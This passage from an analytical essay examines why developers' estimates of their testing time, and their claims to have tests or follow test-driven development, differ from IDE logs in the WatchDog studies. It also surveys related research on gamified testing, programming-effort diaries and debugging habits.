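A wrong forecast might only mean that developers wrote fewer tests than they intended, perhaps because a deadline moved or the production code was harder than expected, whereas a wrong recollection would mean that they have a false picture of their past work. Developers who install a tool that measures testing may also be more likely than others to have good intentions about testing.

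A gap can also arise if the estimate covers the whole project but the log covers only part of it. Earlier studies of code repositories, co-written by Zaidman, found that developers tend to work on production code for a long period and then switch to tests. If a developer removes the plugin before that switch, the measured share of testing will be too low even if the estimate was right. Beller and colleagues saw this as a weakness of their five-month study and extended the collection period to 2.5 years, but many users still supplied only a little data.

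Short recordings do not seem to be the main cause, although the 2019 paper does not break the gap down by recording length. If short recordings had greatly lowered the measured share of testing, that share should have been higher in the normalised sample, where every user had supplied at least 88 sessions. It was 26.2 percent in that sample, slightly below the 28 percent per project in the full data.

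Abandoned plans are harder to rule out. They could explain the entire gap even if developers were right about how they had spent their time. The survey therefore can't support the claim that developers "think they test half of their time."

### What respondents counted as testing

"Testing" can include clicking through the program by hand, which the plugins do not count. Beller and colleagues say their survey asked specifically about JUnit tests to avoid this misunderstanding. Some respondents may still have counted manual testing, since many developers do it. In *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (Straubinger and Fraser, 2023), 284 software professionals reported which kinds of tests they write or perform. Manual tests were the most common, at 56 percent, ahead of unit tests at 52 percent.

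For manual testing to explain the whole Eclipse gap, developers would have had to include about 30 hours of it in their estimates for every 100 hours of recorded reading and typing, because (27 + 30) ÷ (100 + 30) is 44 percent. That is a lot, but not impossible for someone building a website or a mobile app.

Respondents may also have counted the time they spent reading production code in order to test it. A developer who writes a test for an existing function usually has to read the function first, and the plugins record this as production work. If Eclipse users regarded 17 of every 73 hours in production files as testing, their average estimate would be correct. Some of this reading certainly happens, since developers spent a steady 20 percent of their activity reading production code in the minutes after a test failed.

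The survey's mention of JUnit does less to prevent this kind of mismatch, because respondents can know what a JUnit test is and still disagree with the researchers about which work counts as JUnit testing. But this explanation applies only where people worked on tests. In more than half of the projects, the plugins recorded no work on tests, so the developers were not reading production code for tests that they then wrote in the IDE.

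Straubinger and Fraser also asked respondents what share of their daily work goes to testing. More than 80 percent put it below 40 percent, and more than 44 percent put it below 20 percent. These answers look much lower than the estimates in the IDE studies, even though the question covered all kinds of tests. The main reason may be that the answers are shares of all work, while the IDE estimates are shares of time spent on code. A developer who spends half of the week on code, and 44 percent of that half on tests, spends 22 percent of the week on tests. Both surveys can therefore be accurate measures of what developers believe. Few developers in the later survey thought that testing took half of their working time, although that is how people usually state the popular belief.

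### Work outside the IDE

Beller and colleagues assume that editing and planning outside the IDE divide between tests and production code in the same ratio as recorded work. This assumption could be wrong by a fair amount and still not explain the gap. Suppose Eclipse users did 50 hours of unrecorded work for every 100 recorded hours. For testing to make up 44 percent of all their work, it would have to take up 39 of those 50 hours, or 78 percent of the time outside the IDE, compared with 27 percent inside it. With less unrecorded work, testing would have to take up an even larger share of it, and below about 30 hours, even spending all of it on testing would not be enough.

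Unrecorded work outside the IDE, such as planning at a whiteboard, could badly distort the figures for one person or team, but it is a weak explanation for an average gap of 17 points. Most developers would have to do a larger share of their testing than of their production work outside the IDE, and it is hard to see why they would. They may well plan production code more, because they have to decide how the parts of a program fit together. In that case, the measured testing share would be too high. Zaidman's version of the question also asks specifically about work in the IDE, so a respondent who took it literally would have left out planning at a whiteboard.

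### Recruitment and awareness of being observed

WatchDog's users knew that it recorded their testing, and people may behave differently when they know someone is observing them (the Hawthorne effect). This should have raised the measured share, as should the advertising aimed at people interested in testing. Neither can explain why the share was lower than the estimates, and the gap might have been wider without them.

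Beller and colleagues doubt that the Hawthorne effect was large. They argue that developers might change their habits for a day but are unlikely to keep it up for months. They also point out that the 192 Eclipse users who opened the statistics view did so only 720 times, and that half of them had it open for 2.4 minutes or less. The second argument is weaker, because developers can know they are being recorded without looking at the statistics.

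Recruitment may also have raised the estimates, a possibility Beller and colleagues don't consider. Eclipse users saw most of the advertising about testing. The plugins detected test work in 46 percent of Eclipse users' projects, compared with 26 percent in IntelliJ and 28 percent in Android Studio, and Beller and colleagues suggest the advertising may explain the difference. Eclipse users also gave the highest estimates. People who care about testing may test more than others but also claim, or hope, to test much more than they do. If so, recruitment widened the gap, and developers in general might overestimate by less than the volunteers did.

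### Research on judging durations

Beller and colleagues also look for an explanation in *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012), a review of psychology and engineering studies on how well people predict the length of a task. They summarize the review as finding that engineers tend to overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones. In more than 60 percent of predictions, the actual duration fell outside a range that the estimators had given with 90 percent confidence. Errors as large as those in the IDE studies are therefore normal, but this alone does not explain why most of them went in the same direction.

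In *How Accurately Do Engineers Predict Software Maintenance Tasks?*, Hatton (2007) found that programmers on two software products consistently overestimated small change requests and underestimated larger ones. Beller and colleagues suggest that developers overestimate testing for the same reason, since it takes less time than production code in most projects.

This is a big step from the evidence, because a small change request might take an hour, while a quarter of the work on a project can take weeks. Developers in the survey also estimated testing as a share of their work, and that share can be wrong even if they judge the test work perfectly. Suppose a developer plans 10 hours of production code and 10 hours of tests. The tests take 10 hours, but the production code takes 30. The estimated share was 50 percent and the measured share is 25 percent, although the developer misjudged only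 the production code. People often underestimate how long future work will take, so this could be a common reason for overestimating testing's share. The published data cannot separate it from a mistake about the tests themselves.

In the Android Studio data, testing took 51 percent of the measured time, about half. Under the pattern that Beller and colleagues describe, developers' estimates should therefore have been accurate on average, but they underestimated testing by 23 percentage points.

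#### A pattern that random error can produce

The rule about small and large tasks may itself be partly a statistical effect. Shape of Code's *A surprising retrospective task estimation dataset* (2024) reanalyzed data from 24,494 people who filled in a questionnaire and then estimated how long it had taken them. The original researchers had fitted this equation, with times in minutes:

estimate = 2 × actual^0.73

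According to this equation, people who took 5 minutes gave an average estimate of about 6.5, and people who took 30 minutes estimated about 24. Short durations appear to be overestimated and long ones underestimated. Fitting the same data in the other direction gives a different result:

actual = 4 × estimate^0.6

People who estimated 10 minutes had taken about 16, and people who estimated 60 had taken about 47. Short estimates were too low and long estimates were too high, which seems to contradict the first result.

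Both equations can describe the same data because both quantities contain random error. People with the shortest actual times include many who happened to be quick that day, so their estimates tend to be higher than their times. Similarly, people with the lowest estimates include many who happened to guess low, so their times tend to be higher than their estimates. Shape of Code also tried a method that assumes equal error in both quantities, and found that people underestimated durations of up to about 75 minutes, but the post's author doesn't know whether the assumption is realistic.

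The measured testing share also contains a lot of random error, especially in short recordings. A developer who happened to write only tests while the plugin was running would appear to have underestimated testing, even if the estimate was accurate. Such errors should cancel out across many projects, so they can't explain the average gap in Eclipse, but they could easily explain the result in Android Studio, where the comparison included only 20 projects.

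Those 20 projects were also not typical. If only 28 percent of the Android Studio projects contained any test work, the average share across all of them could be at most 28 percent, even if developers in that 28 percent had worked only on tests. The reported average of 51 percent must therefore come from a selected group with unusually high test activity. The same applies to IntelliJ, where 26 percent of projects contained test work and the reported average share was 38 percent. The reversal in Android Studio is therefore weak evidence against any of the explanations, and the same selection may partly explain the apparent accuracy of IntelliJ users.

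#### Memory and dislike of testing

Developers may also misremember how long past work took. Beller and colleagues cite research by Roy and colleagues suggesting that such memory errors cause people's predictions to go wrong. This would change testing's share only if the error differed between tests and production code. If a developer remembers both as taking twice as long as they did, the share stays the same.

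Dislike of testing could lead developers to overestimate the time they spend on it. Zaidman compared programming to cooking and testing to washing up. Someone who enjoys cooking may feel that it took half an hour and that the dishes took much longer. Zaidman called this explanation an assumption. Straubinger and Fraser's survey supports the premise that developers enjoy testing less than coding, since 58 percent of respondents preferred writing code to writing tests. However, about half said they test for personal satisfaction, so dislike of testing is far from universal.

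There is no direct evidence that disliking tests leads developers to overestimate their testing effort, because the IDE studies did not ask how much people enjoyed the work. Beller and colleagues also mention a tendency to overestimate easy tasks and underestimate difficult ones. This would lead developers to underestimate testing, since only 13 percent of Straubinger and Fraser's respondents found tests easy to write. Beller and colleagues suggest that good tools make testing easier in Android Studio, so the same tendency should produce an overestimate there, but the recordings show an underestimate. Dislike could fit that result only if Android developers enjoyed testing more than production work, which nobody has checked.

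### What feedback changes

If developers misjudge their testing because they have no record of it, showing them a record should help. Experience does not seem to be a substitute, since the consultant who estimated 20 percent and measured 6 percent specialized in software quality and had used WatchDog for a long time. Beller and colleagues cite another study by Roy and colleagues in which people's predictions became quite accurate once they had written records of their past predictions. Similarly, the advice summarized on AcaWiki is that estimators should use their past errors to set the minimum and maximum for the next estimate.

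WatchDog's project report puts the developer's estimate next to the measured share, so it could serve as such a record. Beller and colleagues hope the report will lead to better estimates, but they did not ask users to estimate again after seeing the first result. Because so few people opened the statistics view, the study would have had little data on its effects in any case.

Stronger feedback can change how people test within an hour. *Improving Testing Behavior by Gamifying IntelliJ* (Straubinger and Fraser, 2024) describes IntelliGame, an IDE plugin that awards trophies for actions such as writing tests, running them and fixing failures. For example, three test runs earn a bronze trophy and 10,000 earn platinum. In the main comparison, 17 participants worked with the trophies and 16 without them. Each had 60 minutes to complete two Java methods and make sure they worked. The researchers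 logged both groups, so awareness of the recording alone cannot explain the difference in how they tested.

In *Gamifying Testing in IntelliJ*, Straubinger, Fulcini and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 174 students, who had 150 minutes to write 11 functions in TypeScript. The table below gives the averages from both experiments. Line coverage is the percentage of the program's lines that the tests run, and the mutation score is the percentage of deliberately inserted faults that the tests detect.

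| Result | 2024, with game | 2024, without | 2025, with game | 2025, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 11.5 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
| Test runs | 22.8 | 10.5 | 47.6 | 21.0 |
| Line coverage | 89% | 48% | 81% | 75% |
| Mutation score | 84% | 44% | 34% | 32% |

In both experiments, participants with the game wrote more tests and ran them about twice as often. But in the larger experiment, the differences in coverage and mutation score were small enough to be due to chance. Straubinger and colleagues conclude that the game may have encouraged quantity over effectiveness.

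Rewards can also make the log misleading. Another group of eight people in the 2024 experiment had instructions to collect as many trophies as possible. Two of them used an IntelliJ feature that repeats tests automatically, and one recorded more than 1.5 million runs and the other 250,000. A company that rewarded developers for their measured testing share could expect similar behavior, such as leaving a test file open and scrolling now and then.

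The game also affected what people reported. In the 2024 exit survey, everyone in the group with trophies said they had actively tested their code, compared with 55 percent of the group without them. This roughly matches the logs, in which 16 of the 17 participants with the game wrote JUnit tests, compared with 10 of the 16 without it. But neither experiment asked participants what share of their time they spent on tests, so neither can show whether feedback makes such estimates more accurate.

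### A study that could separate the explanations

A new study could keep the IDE recording and vary how and when participants are asked for estimates. Randomly assigning participants to different versions of the survey would mostly average out other differences between them.

| Change | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| Start the slider at 20, 50 or 80 percent, or use an empty box | Estimates that follow the starting position point to anchoring |
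| Ask for a forecast before a month of work and a recollection of the same month afterward | A wrong forecast with an accurate recollection points to abandoned plans |
| Ask some people about "testing" and others about work in JUnit files | Higher estimates for "testing" point to a broader definition |
| Ask for hours on tests and hours on production code separately | The error in each shows whether people overestimate tests or underestimate production code |
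| Ask at random moments what the developer is doing and why | Frequent test work outside the IDE, or in production files, points to a gap in the log |
| Ask how much the developer enjoys each kind of work | Larger overestimates among people who dislike tests support Zaidman's suggestion |
| Show weekly results to half of the participants | Better estimates in that half would show that a lack of records contributes |

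The random questions would have to be rare, because frequent interruptions could change how people work. The weekly results could also lead people to test more, which could make an estimate accurate without the developer correcting it. The researchers would therefore need to compare both the estimates and the measured shares between the two halves.

The slider test would be the easiest to run. Assuming individual estimates vary with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, two groups of roughly 220 people each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point effect. The WatchDog studies had survey responses from 2,291 registrations, so randomizing the slider's starting position could have settled the question without additional participants. Publishing each project's estimate next to its measured share and recorded hours would also let other researchers check whether the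 gap persists in long recordings and in projects where developers worked on tests.

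## Claims to have tests and to follow test-driven development, checked against the log

When developers registered a project with WatchDog, they also reported whether it had JUnit tests and whether they followed test-driven development (TDD), the practice of writing a failing test before the code that makes it pass. These practice claims are closer to "I tested it" than a time estimate is, because developers don't have to add up hours to make them.

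### Projects said to have JUnit tests

Beller and colleagues searched the recordings of projects whose developers said they had JUnit tests for evidence that the developer had read, edited or run at least one test. They found it in only 43 percent of these projects (42 percent in Eclipse, 61 percent in IntelliJ and 32 percent in Android Studio). In the normalised sample of heavy users, the figure was 73 percent.

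The figure rises with longer observation because a plugin can only record a test if the developer works with one while the plugin is running. Suppose a developer truthfully claims to have tests and works with them in one session out of ten. A recording of five sessions has a 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent, chance of including at least one of those sessions. With 40 sessions, the chance is more than 98 percent.

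Many recordings were about as short as the first one. Projects in which the plugins found tests that the IDE could run had about 100 sessions each, while the others averaged about six. This may be partly because projects with tests are larger and last longer, but six sessions are too few to conclude that a project has no tests. Beller and colleagues overlooked this problem in their 2015 paper. The recordings in that round supported 47 percent of the claims, and they wrote that the other developers had not touched a single test "within five months". The whole study lasted five months, but the average project in it had only 12 sessions.

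Longer observation may explain only part of the rise from 43 to 73 percent. The normalised sample also contains more experienced developers, who may be more likely to work on tests or to know whether their project has any.

That leaves 27 percent of the claims in the normalised sample without support. Some of these projects may still have had too little data, because the 88 sessions per person are spread across all of that person's projects, or about 37 per project. In others, a colleague may have written the tests. *Quality Assurance Awareness in Open Source Software Projects on GitHub* (Khatami and Zaidman, 2023) surveyed 471 developers, mostly from active projects with more than 50 contributors, and 87.5 percent said their project had automated tests. A developer on a project of that size can truthfully say it has tests without ever opening one. Other developers may have planned to write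 tests and never done it, or answered carelessly. These cases can't be told apart from the recordings, and the researchers did not search the projects' files, which would have settled many of them.

Beller and colleagues call the projects whose recordings matched their claims "truth tellers". The label is unfair to the other projects, because their recordings show only that one person did not touch a test while the plugin was recording.

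Projects whose developers claimed to have tests were about two and a half times as likely as projects overall to have tests in the recordings. The plugins found tests that the IDE could run in 17 percent of all projects, and JUnit tests in 43 percent of the projects whose developers claimed to have them. In the normalised sample, the figures were 29 and 73 percent.

In the small IntelliJ study, Levaja found JUnit tests in 73 percent of the projects whose developers claimed to have them, but also in some projects whose developers had not claimed any. Some of those developers may have skipped the survey, which was optional by then. Others may not have known about tests that someone else had written.

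### How often developers ran their tests

In the largest round, 594 projects had tests that the IDE could run, and the plugins recorded at least one test run in 431 of them (73 percent). In the other 163, the developer had read or edited a test but never run one in the IDE.

Runs were much rarer at the level of single sessions. Developers could have run a test in 59,198 sessions, because the project contained one at some point in the study. They did so in 4,726 of them, or 8 percent. In those sessions, they ran tests 15 times on average. The two earlier datasets show a similar pattern:

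| | 416 Eclipse developers | Levaja's 33 IntelliJ users | 2,443 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a test run | 527 of 3,424 (15%) | 134 of 1,184 (11%) | 4,726 of 59,198 (8%) |
| Average runs in those sessions | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| Runs that failed | 65% | 65% | 57% |
| Correlation of runs with changes to tests | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Correlation of runs with changes to production code | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

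The students at Delft ran tests more regularly, about 4.5 times a day or once every 50 minutes of recorded time. Beller and colleagues had expected more frequent runs.

The 8 percent is a share of sessions, so it doesn't show that 92 percent of changes went untested. A session may be an afternoon's programming or a two-minute look at one file, and a developer who changed nothing had no reason to run a test. The researchers also counted every session of a project if they found a test in it at any point, so some of the sessions took place before the project had any tests. A better measure would be the share of sessions with changes to production code that also included a test run, but the published results don't include it.

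A recorded test run is also weak evidence that the program worked. More than half of all runs failed, which is normal while a developer is still writing the code or the test. In the 2015 data, half of the runs included no more than 1 percent of the project's tests, and only 3.7 percent of runs included all of them. A developer who says "I ran the tests" after a small run may mean the one test that seemed relevant. Running only that test can be sensible, but it doesn't show whether the change broke something elsewhere in the program.

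The published IntelliJ figures contain a mistake that also affects the previous section. Beller and colleagues list 88 IntelliJ projects with runnable tests, which is 42 percent of the 212 registered, but they give the share as 22 percent. They also report that only 26 percent of IntelliJ projects showed any test work. That would be about 55 projects, fewer than the 88 with runnable tests. The true share was probably well above 26 percent, so the IntelliJ projects with time estimates may have been a less unusual selection than that figure suggested.

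### Did developers retest what they changed?

A reviewer may assume that a developer reran the tests after changing a program. Beller and colleagues looked for a link between changes and test runs by adding up each in every session and calculating the rank correlation, which compares the order of the sessions on the two measures. A coefficient of 1 means the sessions with more changes always had more test runs, 0 means there is no such tendency, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed.

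Developers who changed more test code in a session also tended to run tests more often, with a correlation of 0.65, which the researchers call moderate. The correlation for production code was weak (0.39), so the size of a change to the program was a poor guide to how often the developer ran tests. This second correlation was stronger in Visual Studio (0.60) and weaker in Android Studio (0.20), although both groups were small.

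Beller and colleagues suggest that developers skip tests when they are sure a change cannot break anything. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask any developers why they skipped tests.

The difference between 0.65 and 0.39 may also be partly due to the method. If the calculation covered all 59,198 sessions, 92 percent of them tied at zero test runs, and ties limit how high a rank correlation can be. Suppose no two sessions had the same amount of production change, and developers ran tests only in the sessions with the most change, with more runs wherever there was more change. The coefficient would still be only about 0.47. The limit is higher for changes to tests, because many sessions presumably contained none and so tied on both measures. Production changes and test runs could therefore be more closely linked than the word "weak" implies.

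Even a coefficient near 1 would not show that developers retested their changes, because session totals omit the order of events. A developer might run the tests 15 times in the morning, rewrite a function in the afternoon and close the IDE without running them again. The session would still count as one with many changes and many test runs.

Old tests may also miss new code. The correlation between changes to production code and changes to tests was only 0.31, so developers often changed the code without changing its tests in the same session.

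### How the researchers recognized TDD

The analysis of TDD did take the order of events into account. Kent Beck, who proposed TDD, described it as a cycle in which the developer writes a test for something the program can't do yet, sees it fail, writes just enough production code to make it pass, and then tidies the code while keeping the tests passing (refactoring).

To find this cycle, Beller and colleagues sorted each session's events by start time and kept only test runs and typing. They then searched the remaining sequence for a fixed pattern.

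The strict version of the pattern has five steps: a passing test run, an edit to the test, a failing run, an edit to the production code and another passing run. The researchers found that hardly anyone can work this way all the time. For example, a Java test for a function that doesn't exist yet won't compile, so the developer has to add at least an empty function before running the test. Developers also skip the first run when they know the tests pass. The lenient version therefore makes the first run optional and allows edits to production code while writing the test.

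Suppose a developer at the online shop adds a charge for express delivery, and the plugin records these events:

1. The developer writes a test that expects express delivery to cost 12 euros.
2. The developer adds an empty function for the charge to the production code.
3. The developer runs the test, which fails.
4. The developer fills in the function.
5. The developer runs the test again, and it passes.

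Most programmers would call this TDD, but it matches only the lenient version of the cycle. The strict version requires a passing run at the start and a failing test before the developer edits production code. If the developer had written the function first and the test afterward, and the test had passed immediately, the sequence would match neither version.

The researchers also counted refactoring as TDD, and they treated any edits between two passing test runs as refactoring. The plugin cannot distinguish edits that only tidied the code from edits that added a feature with no test. Refactoring made up 69 percent of the TDD activity of developers who matched the strict version of TDD and about half for those who matched the lenient one, so the published shares of TDD could be too high.

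Other tools label everything the developer does. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016) used Besouro, an Eclipse add-on that divides the work into short cycles and classifies each as one of five kinds. These include test-first, refactoring and "test-last production", in which the developer writes the production code before the test. With labels like these, the WatchDog researchers could have reported what developers who claimed to follow TDD were doing instead.

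### What became of the TDD claims

Developers said they used TDD in 574 projects. Beller and colleagues found it in 47 of them, or 8 percent.

The discussion section of the same paper gives the share as 12 percent, which does not fit these numbers, so 8 percent is the figure to use. The 12 percent is probably left over from the 2015 paper, where Beller and colleagues confirmed 12 of 93 claims (strictly, 13 percent) and wrote almost the same sentence. The later discussion also repeats the 2015 result that 65 percent of test runs fail, although the new figure was 57 percent.

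The researchers don't say which version of the pattern the 47 projects matched. It was probably the lenient one, because only 42 WatchDog users matched the strict version in any project. A single match seems to have been enough to count a project, since the researchers describe these projects as following TDD "to a small degree".

Of all 2,443 developers, 43 matched the strict definition of TDD at least once and 136 matched the lenient one. Only 16 followed even the lenient definition for more than a fifth of their work. In the normalised sample, 6 percent of users matched the strict definition and 22 percent the lenient one. These users were mostly experienced, and even the developer with the highest share of TDD showed none in most sessions.

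But the 8 percent is too low as an estimate of how many TDD claims were true, because the pattern requires test runs and many projects had none recorded. Only about 400 of the projects with survey data had a recorded run, so at least 170 of the 574 claims came from projects without one, and the real number is probably much higher. Among projects whose developers claimed to have JUnit tests, the plugins found tests in 43 percent, and developers ran tests in about 73 percent of projects that had them. If the TDD projects were similar, a rough estimate is that 31 percent of them, or about 180, had a recorded run. The 47 projects that matched the pattern would be 26 percent of those.

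Even 26 percent would leave most of the claims unconfirmed. Part of the reason may be that the survey question in TestRoots' *Your WatchDog Report*, "Do you follow TDD?", allows only yes or no as an answer. Someone who uses TDD only for difficult functions cannot answer it accurately. In June 2017, the project with the second-highest TDD share among WatchDog users belonged to "Let's Developer", a YouTube channel that teaches the method, and it followed TDD in 37 percent of its changes. If a TDD teacher reaches only 37 percent, a developer with a much lower share could still answer "yes" in good faith.

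Developers may also think TDD just means automated testing, a misconception that Beller and colleagues say was common in earlier research. In 2015 they thought it might help explain the low numbers, but in their later paper they consider this unlikely, because Beck himself describes TDD as driving development with automated tests. Their reasoning is not convincing. Beck's method also requires writing the test first, and a developer who writes automated tests afterward could easily overlook that requirement and answer "yes".

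Beller and colleagues' other explanations mostly concern why developers don't use TDD, such as time pressure, doubts about its value or graphical interfaces that are hard to test first. These reasons don't explain why developers would falsely claim to use it. A better explanation is that they think they are following TDD when they are not. Beller and colleagues cite an experiment by Romano and colleagues in which both novices and experts applied TDD only superficially, even though the experiment was about TDD.

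*Analyzing The Effects of Test Driven Development In GitHub* looked outside the IDE, at 256,572 Java projects on GitHub. Beller and colleagues cite its finding that 3.7 percent of projects appeared to use TDD. This method doesn't depend on where developers ran their tests, so it supports the conclusion that TDD is uncommon. But a project's history usually shows only finished pieces of work, so a test written just before the code may look the same as one written just after. The study also can't show whether individual developers' claims were true.

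### Tests that ran outside the IDE

The strongest objection to these results is that developers can run tests where the plugins don't record them. They may run them from a terminal, or leave them to a CI server, as the developers of Eclipse's user interface do. Levaja also suspected that IntelliJ users ran tests in other tools or on a server.

The objection has little bearing on the 43 percent, because opening or editing a test in the IDE was enough to confirm a claim to have tests, but it could greatly change the 8 percent of sessions with a test run. It also matters for TDD, because a developer who writes tests first but runs them all in a terminal leaves only a series of edits in the recording, which cannot match either version of the TDD pattern.

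Beller and colleagues reply that their conclusions cover only testing in the IDE, and that CI cannot fully explain the low figures because it serves a different purpose. CI is much slower, taking about 20 minutes to return a result. Tests cause only about 4 percent of Java builds to fail on the server, whereas 57 percent of test runs in the IDE fail.

This answer is fairly good for TDD, because a developer who needs to see a test fail and then pass every few minutes can't wait 20 minutes each time. It is much weaker for testing in general, since someone who only wants to know whether a finished change works can easily wait. The low failure rate on the server could even mean that developers had already tested their changes elsewhere before submitting them.

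The reply also does not account for the command line, where a test runs about as quickly as it does in the IDE. The 163 projects in which developers read or edited tests but never ran them in the IDE suggest that some developers may have used the command line instead. Some may only have read the tests, but those who kept editing them probably ran them somewhere. In Android Studio, the plugins recorded a run in only 37 percent of the projects with runnable tests.

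For tests to have run in half of the 59,198 sessions, developers must have run them only outside the IDE in almost 25,000 sessions, more than five times the number with a recorded run. That is a lot for people whose IDE can run a test with a click, but some teams work this way, and nobody measured how many. Beller and colleagues say that developers increasingly prefer to leave tests to a server, citing anecdotes and their own low figures. But it's impossible to tell from those figures whether the missing tests ran at all, or where.

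Levaja proposed looking at each project's build files, which list the tools that compile and test it. This would show which projects were set up to run tests outside the IDE. Researchers would also need terminal or server records to find out whether those tests were run on a particular change.

### What the study did not compare

The researchers never checked a developer's claim to have verified a particular change against the recording of that change. Such claims could therefore be false more or less often than claims to have tests or to follow test-driven development.

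WatchDog stored the order of edits and test runs, along with the result of each run, so the researchers could have counted how often a passing run followed the last edit in a session. To compare those counts with developers' claims, they would have needed to ask developers about each change as they submitted it, and to record the time of submission, which WatchDog's intervals do not mark. They would also have needed the results from terminals and servers, because otherwise a developer who truthfully claimed to have tested a change outside the IDE would have looked like one who had not tested it.

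## Other studies that compared programmers' accounts with records

Later papers, including the survey by Straubinger and Fraser, cite the gap between estimated and actual testing effort in the WatchDog studies as a general fact about developers. The evidence comes mostly from one plugin and one survey question, so it matters whether programmers also misjudge other parts of their work.

Programmers' accounts can be compared fairly with records only if both cover the same people, activity and period. Otherwise, a difference between them may be unrelated to how accurately the programmers report. Few studies meet all three conditions.

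### Hours that programmers wrote down

In the Personal Software Process (PSP), programmers record the time they spend on each phase of their work, such as design, coding and testing, along with every fault they find. Johnson and Disney (1999) checked the records that ten people had kept by hand for 89 projects on a PSP course. They found 1,539 errors in the records, about 17 per project. Correcting these errors significantly changed some of the results that PSP users rely on to judge their progress.

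In *Analysis of Design Defect Injection and Removal in PSP*, Vallespir and Nichols (2011) report that errors made up 5 percent of the data and that many or most of them came from the students' calculations. These errors are weak evidence of poor memory or careless reporting, because a student can record the right times and still add them up wrongly.

However, Johnson and Disney had no independent record of the work. They could find entries that contradicted each other, but if a student worked for 60 minutes and wrote down 40, that entry might not contradict any other. The true error rate could therefore be well above 5 percent, and the study can't show whether people reported too much time or too little.

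In *Combining Self-reported and Automatic Data to Improve Programming Effort Measurement*, Hochstein, Basili and colleagues (2005) asked graduate students at four American universities to log their hours on programming assignments. For a second record, they modified the compiler to save the time of each use. They combined these times with the students' answers about breaks to calculate how long each student had worked.

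In 56 comparisons, each covering one student on one assignment, students reported an average of 3.7 hours more than the researchers calculated. Hochstein and colleagues give this as 26 percent of the average effort, which implies about 16 reported hours for every 12.4 calculated, a ratio of 1.3. Some students overreported and others underreported, often by much more than the average. One reported 63 hours for one assignment, far more than the compiler records indicated. Three others reported one hour each, although the compiler records showed more than ten.

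Some of the 3.7 hours was probably real work that the compiler missed. When Hochstein and colleagues sat beside a professional programmer for nine hours over six sessions, the compiler method underestimated the time worked by 8 percent. If it missed the same proportion of the students' work, their average overestimate would fall from about 30 to about 20 percent.

The programmer's own log, which recorded the start and stop time of each activity, was only 1 percent too low. In an earlier two-hour observation, another programmer logged only the number of hours, mostly in quarter and half hours, and ended up 13 percent too high. Recording exact times probably made the first log more accurate, but the two programmers also worked on different problems, and both had an observer next to them.

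Developers can be nearly as accurate when they fill in a diary at the end of the day. Hochstein and colleagues describe a study by Perry and colleagues, who compared developers' diaries with direct observation over five days. On average, the diaries overstated working time by 2.8 percent per day. The overlap between diary and observation ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 across developers, and each person tended to err in the same direction every time. Interruptions that people had forgotten by the evening were a major source of error.

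Asking more often doesn't always produce better answers. The modified compiler asked students to say how long they had been working if they had just come back from a break. More than half of the answers came less than three minutes after the previous compile, which left little time for a break worth reporting. Hochstein and colleagues concluded that these students had either misunderstood the question or typed a number to get past it. To estimate the length of real breaks, the researchers excluded everyone who had given such an answer, which reduced the data from about 18,000 compiles to 5,000.

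The observations also showed that automatic records can miss work. The professional once spent 20 minutes looking at source code and the output of earlier runs without causing a recorded event. WatchDog would have registered any scrolling, but its 16-second inactivity limit would have excluded the rest of that time. Hochstein and colleagues allowed gaps of up to 45 minutes, and their estimate from all data sources combined was within 1 percent of the observed time.

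### What developers did during one day

Google's researchers tested their logs against diaries and found mostly good agreement. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, 2020) describes InSession, a system that combines data from dozens of tools, including code editors, the build system, the CI system and about 90 command-line programs. It covers much of the work outside the editor that WatchDog could not record. InSession groups events into one stretch of work if they belong to the same task and are no more than ten minutes apart.

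Twenty-five engineers kept a diary for a day. The researchers compared each diary with the logs using a score that runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement:

score = 2 × proportion of agreement − 1

| Activity | Score | Proportion of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.84 | 92% |
| Reviewing other people's code | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| Meetings | 0.74 | 87% |
| Reading documentation | 0.70 | 85% |
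| Coding | 0.69 | 84.5% |
| Any development work | 0.45 | 72.5% |

Jaspan and colleagues used email and meetings as their benchmark because these seemed the easiest to measure. By that standard, the logs and diaries agreed well about code review and reasonably well about coding and documentation. They agreed poorly about "development time", which covers every kind of development activity. Developers may define this category differently from the people who wrote the software that measured it, much as respondents to the WatchDog survey may have had their own idea of what counts as testing.

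The scores can overstate agreement about short activities. If an engineer's diary shows half an hour of code review in the morning but the log shows it in the afternoon, the two disagree for one hour of an eight-hour day and agree for the other seven, when both show no review. The score would be 0.75, even though they never agree on when the engineer was reviewing code. This matters less for coding, which usually takes up more of the day.

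For each activity, the researchers also examined the three engineers with the lowest scores. Some had used tools that InSession didn't cover or attended meetings that were missing from its data. Others had done several things at once or forgotten to write something in the diary. The disagreement therefore partly reflects gaps in InSession's data as well as the engineers' errors. The published scores don't show whether the diaries contained more hours than the logs. Testing was not one of the seven activities.

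Google has also used self-reports to check log-based measures of things that software cannot observe directly. In *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow*, Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2023) built a measure of focused work from records of related actions, then validated it against diaries and quarterly surveys. The engineers' accounts served as the standard because only the engineers knew whether they had felt focused.

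### How developers say they find bugs

The Delft group found a larger gap between accounts and records when it studied debugging, the work of finding and fixing faults. For *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (2018), Beller, Spruit and colleagues surveyed 176 developers and separately recorded 458 WatchDog users in Eclipse and IntelliJ. In the survey, 81 percent said they used their IDE's debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that the developer can inspect it. Only 29 percent of the recorded users started one during the recordings.

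This gap looks bigger than the one for testing, but only six people took part in both the survey and the recordings. The two groups also differed in experience. About 10 percent of the survey respondents had up to two years' experience, compared with 68 percent of the recorded users who answered the question. Beller and colleagues report these figures but argue that the groups were similar, including in experience. The survey probably also attracted people with a special interest in debugging.

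The recordings were also short. Half of the users supplied data for six days or less, a period that may not have included a bug that needed the debugger. All of the 48 users with the most sessions had used it. The survey answers may therefore have been accurate, and the 29 percent mostly reflects how little of the typical user's work was recorded. Developers can also debug without the debugger by adding print statements, which make the program write out what it is doing. WatchDog couldn't detect these, and 72 percent of survey respondents said they used them.

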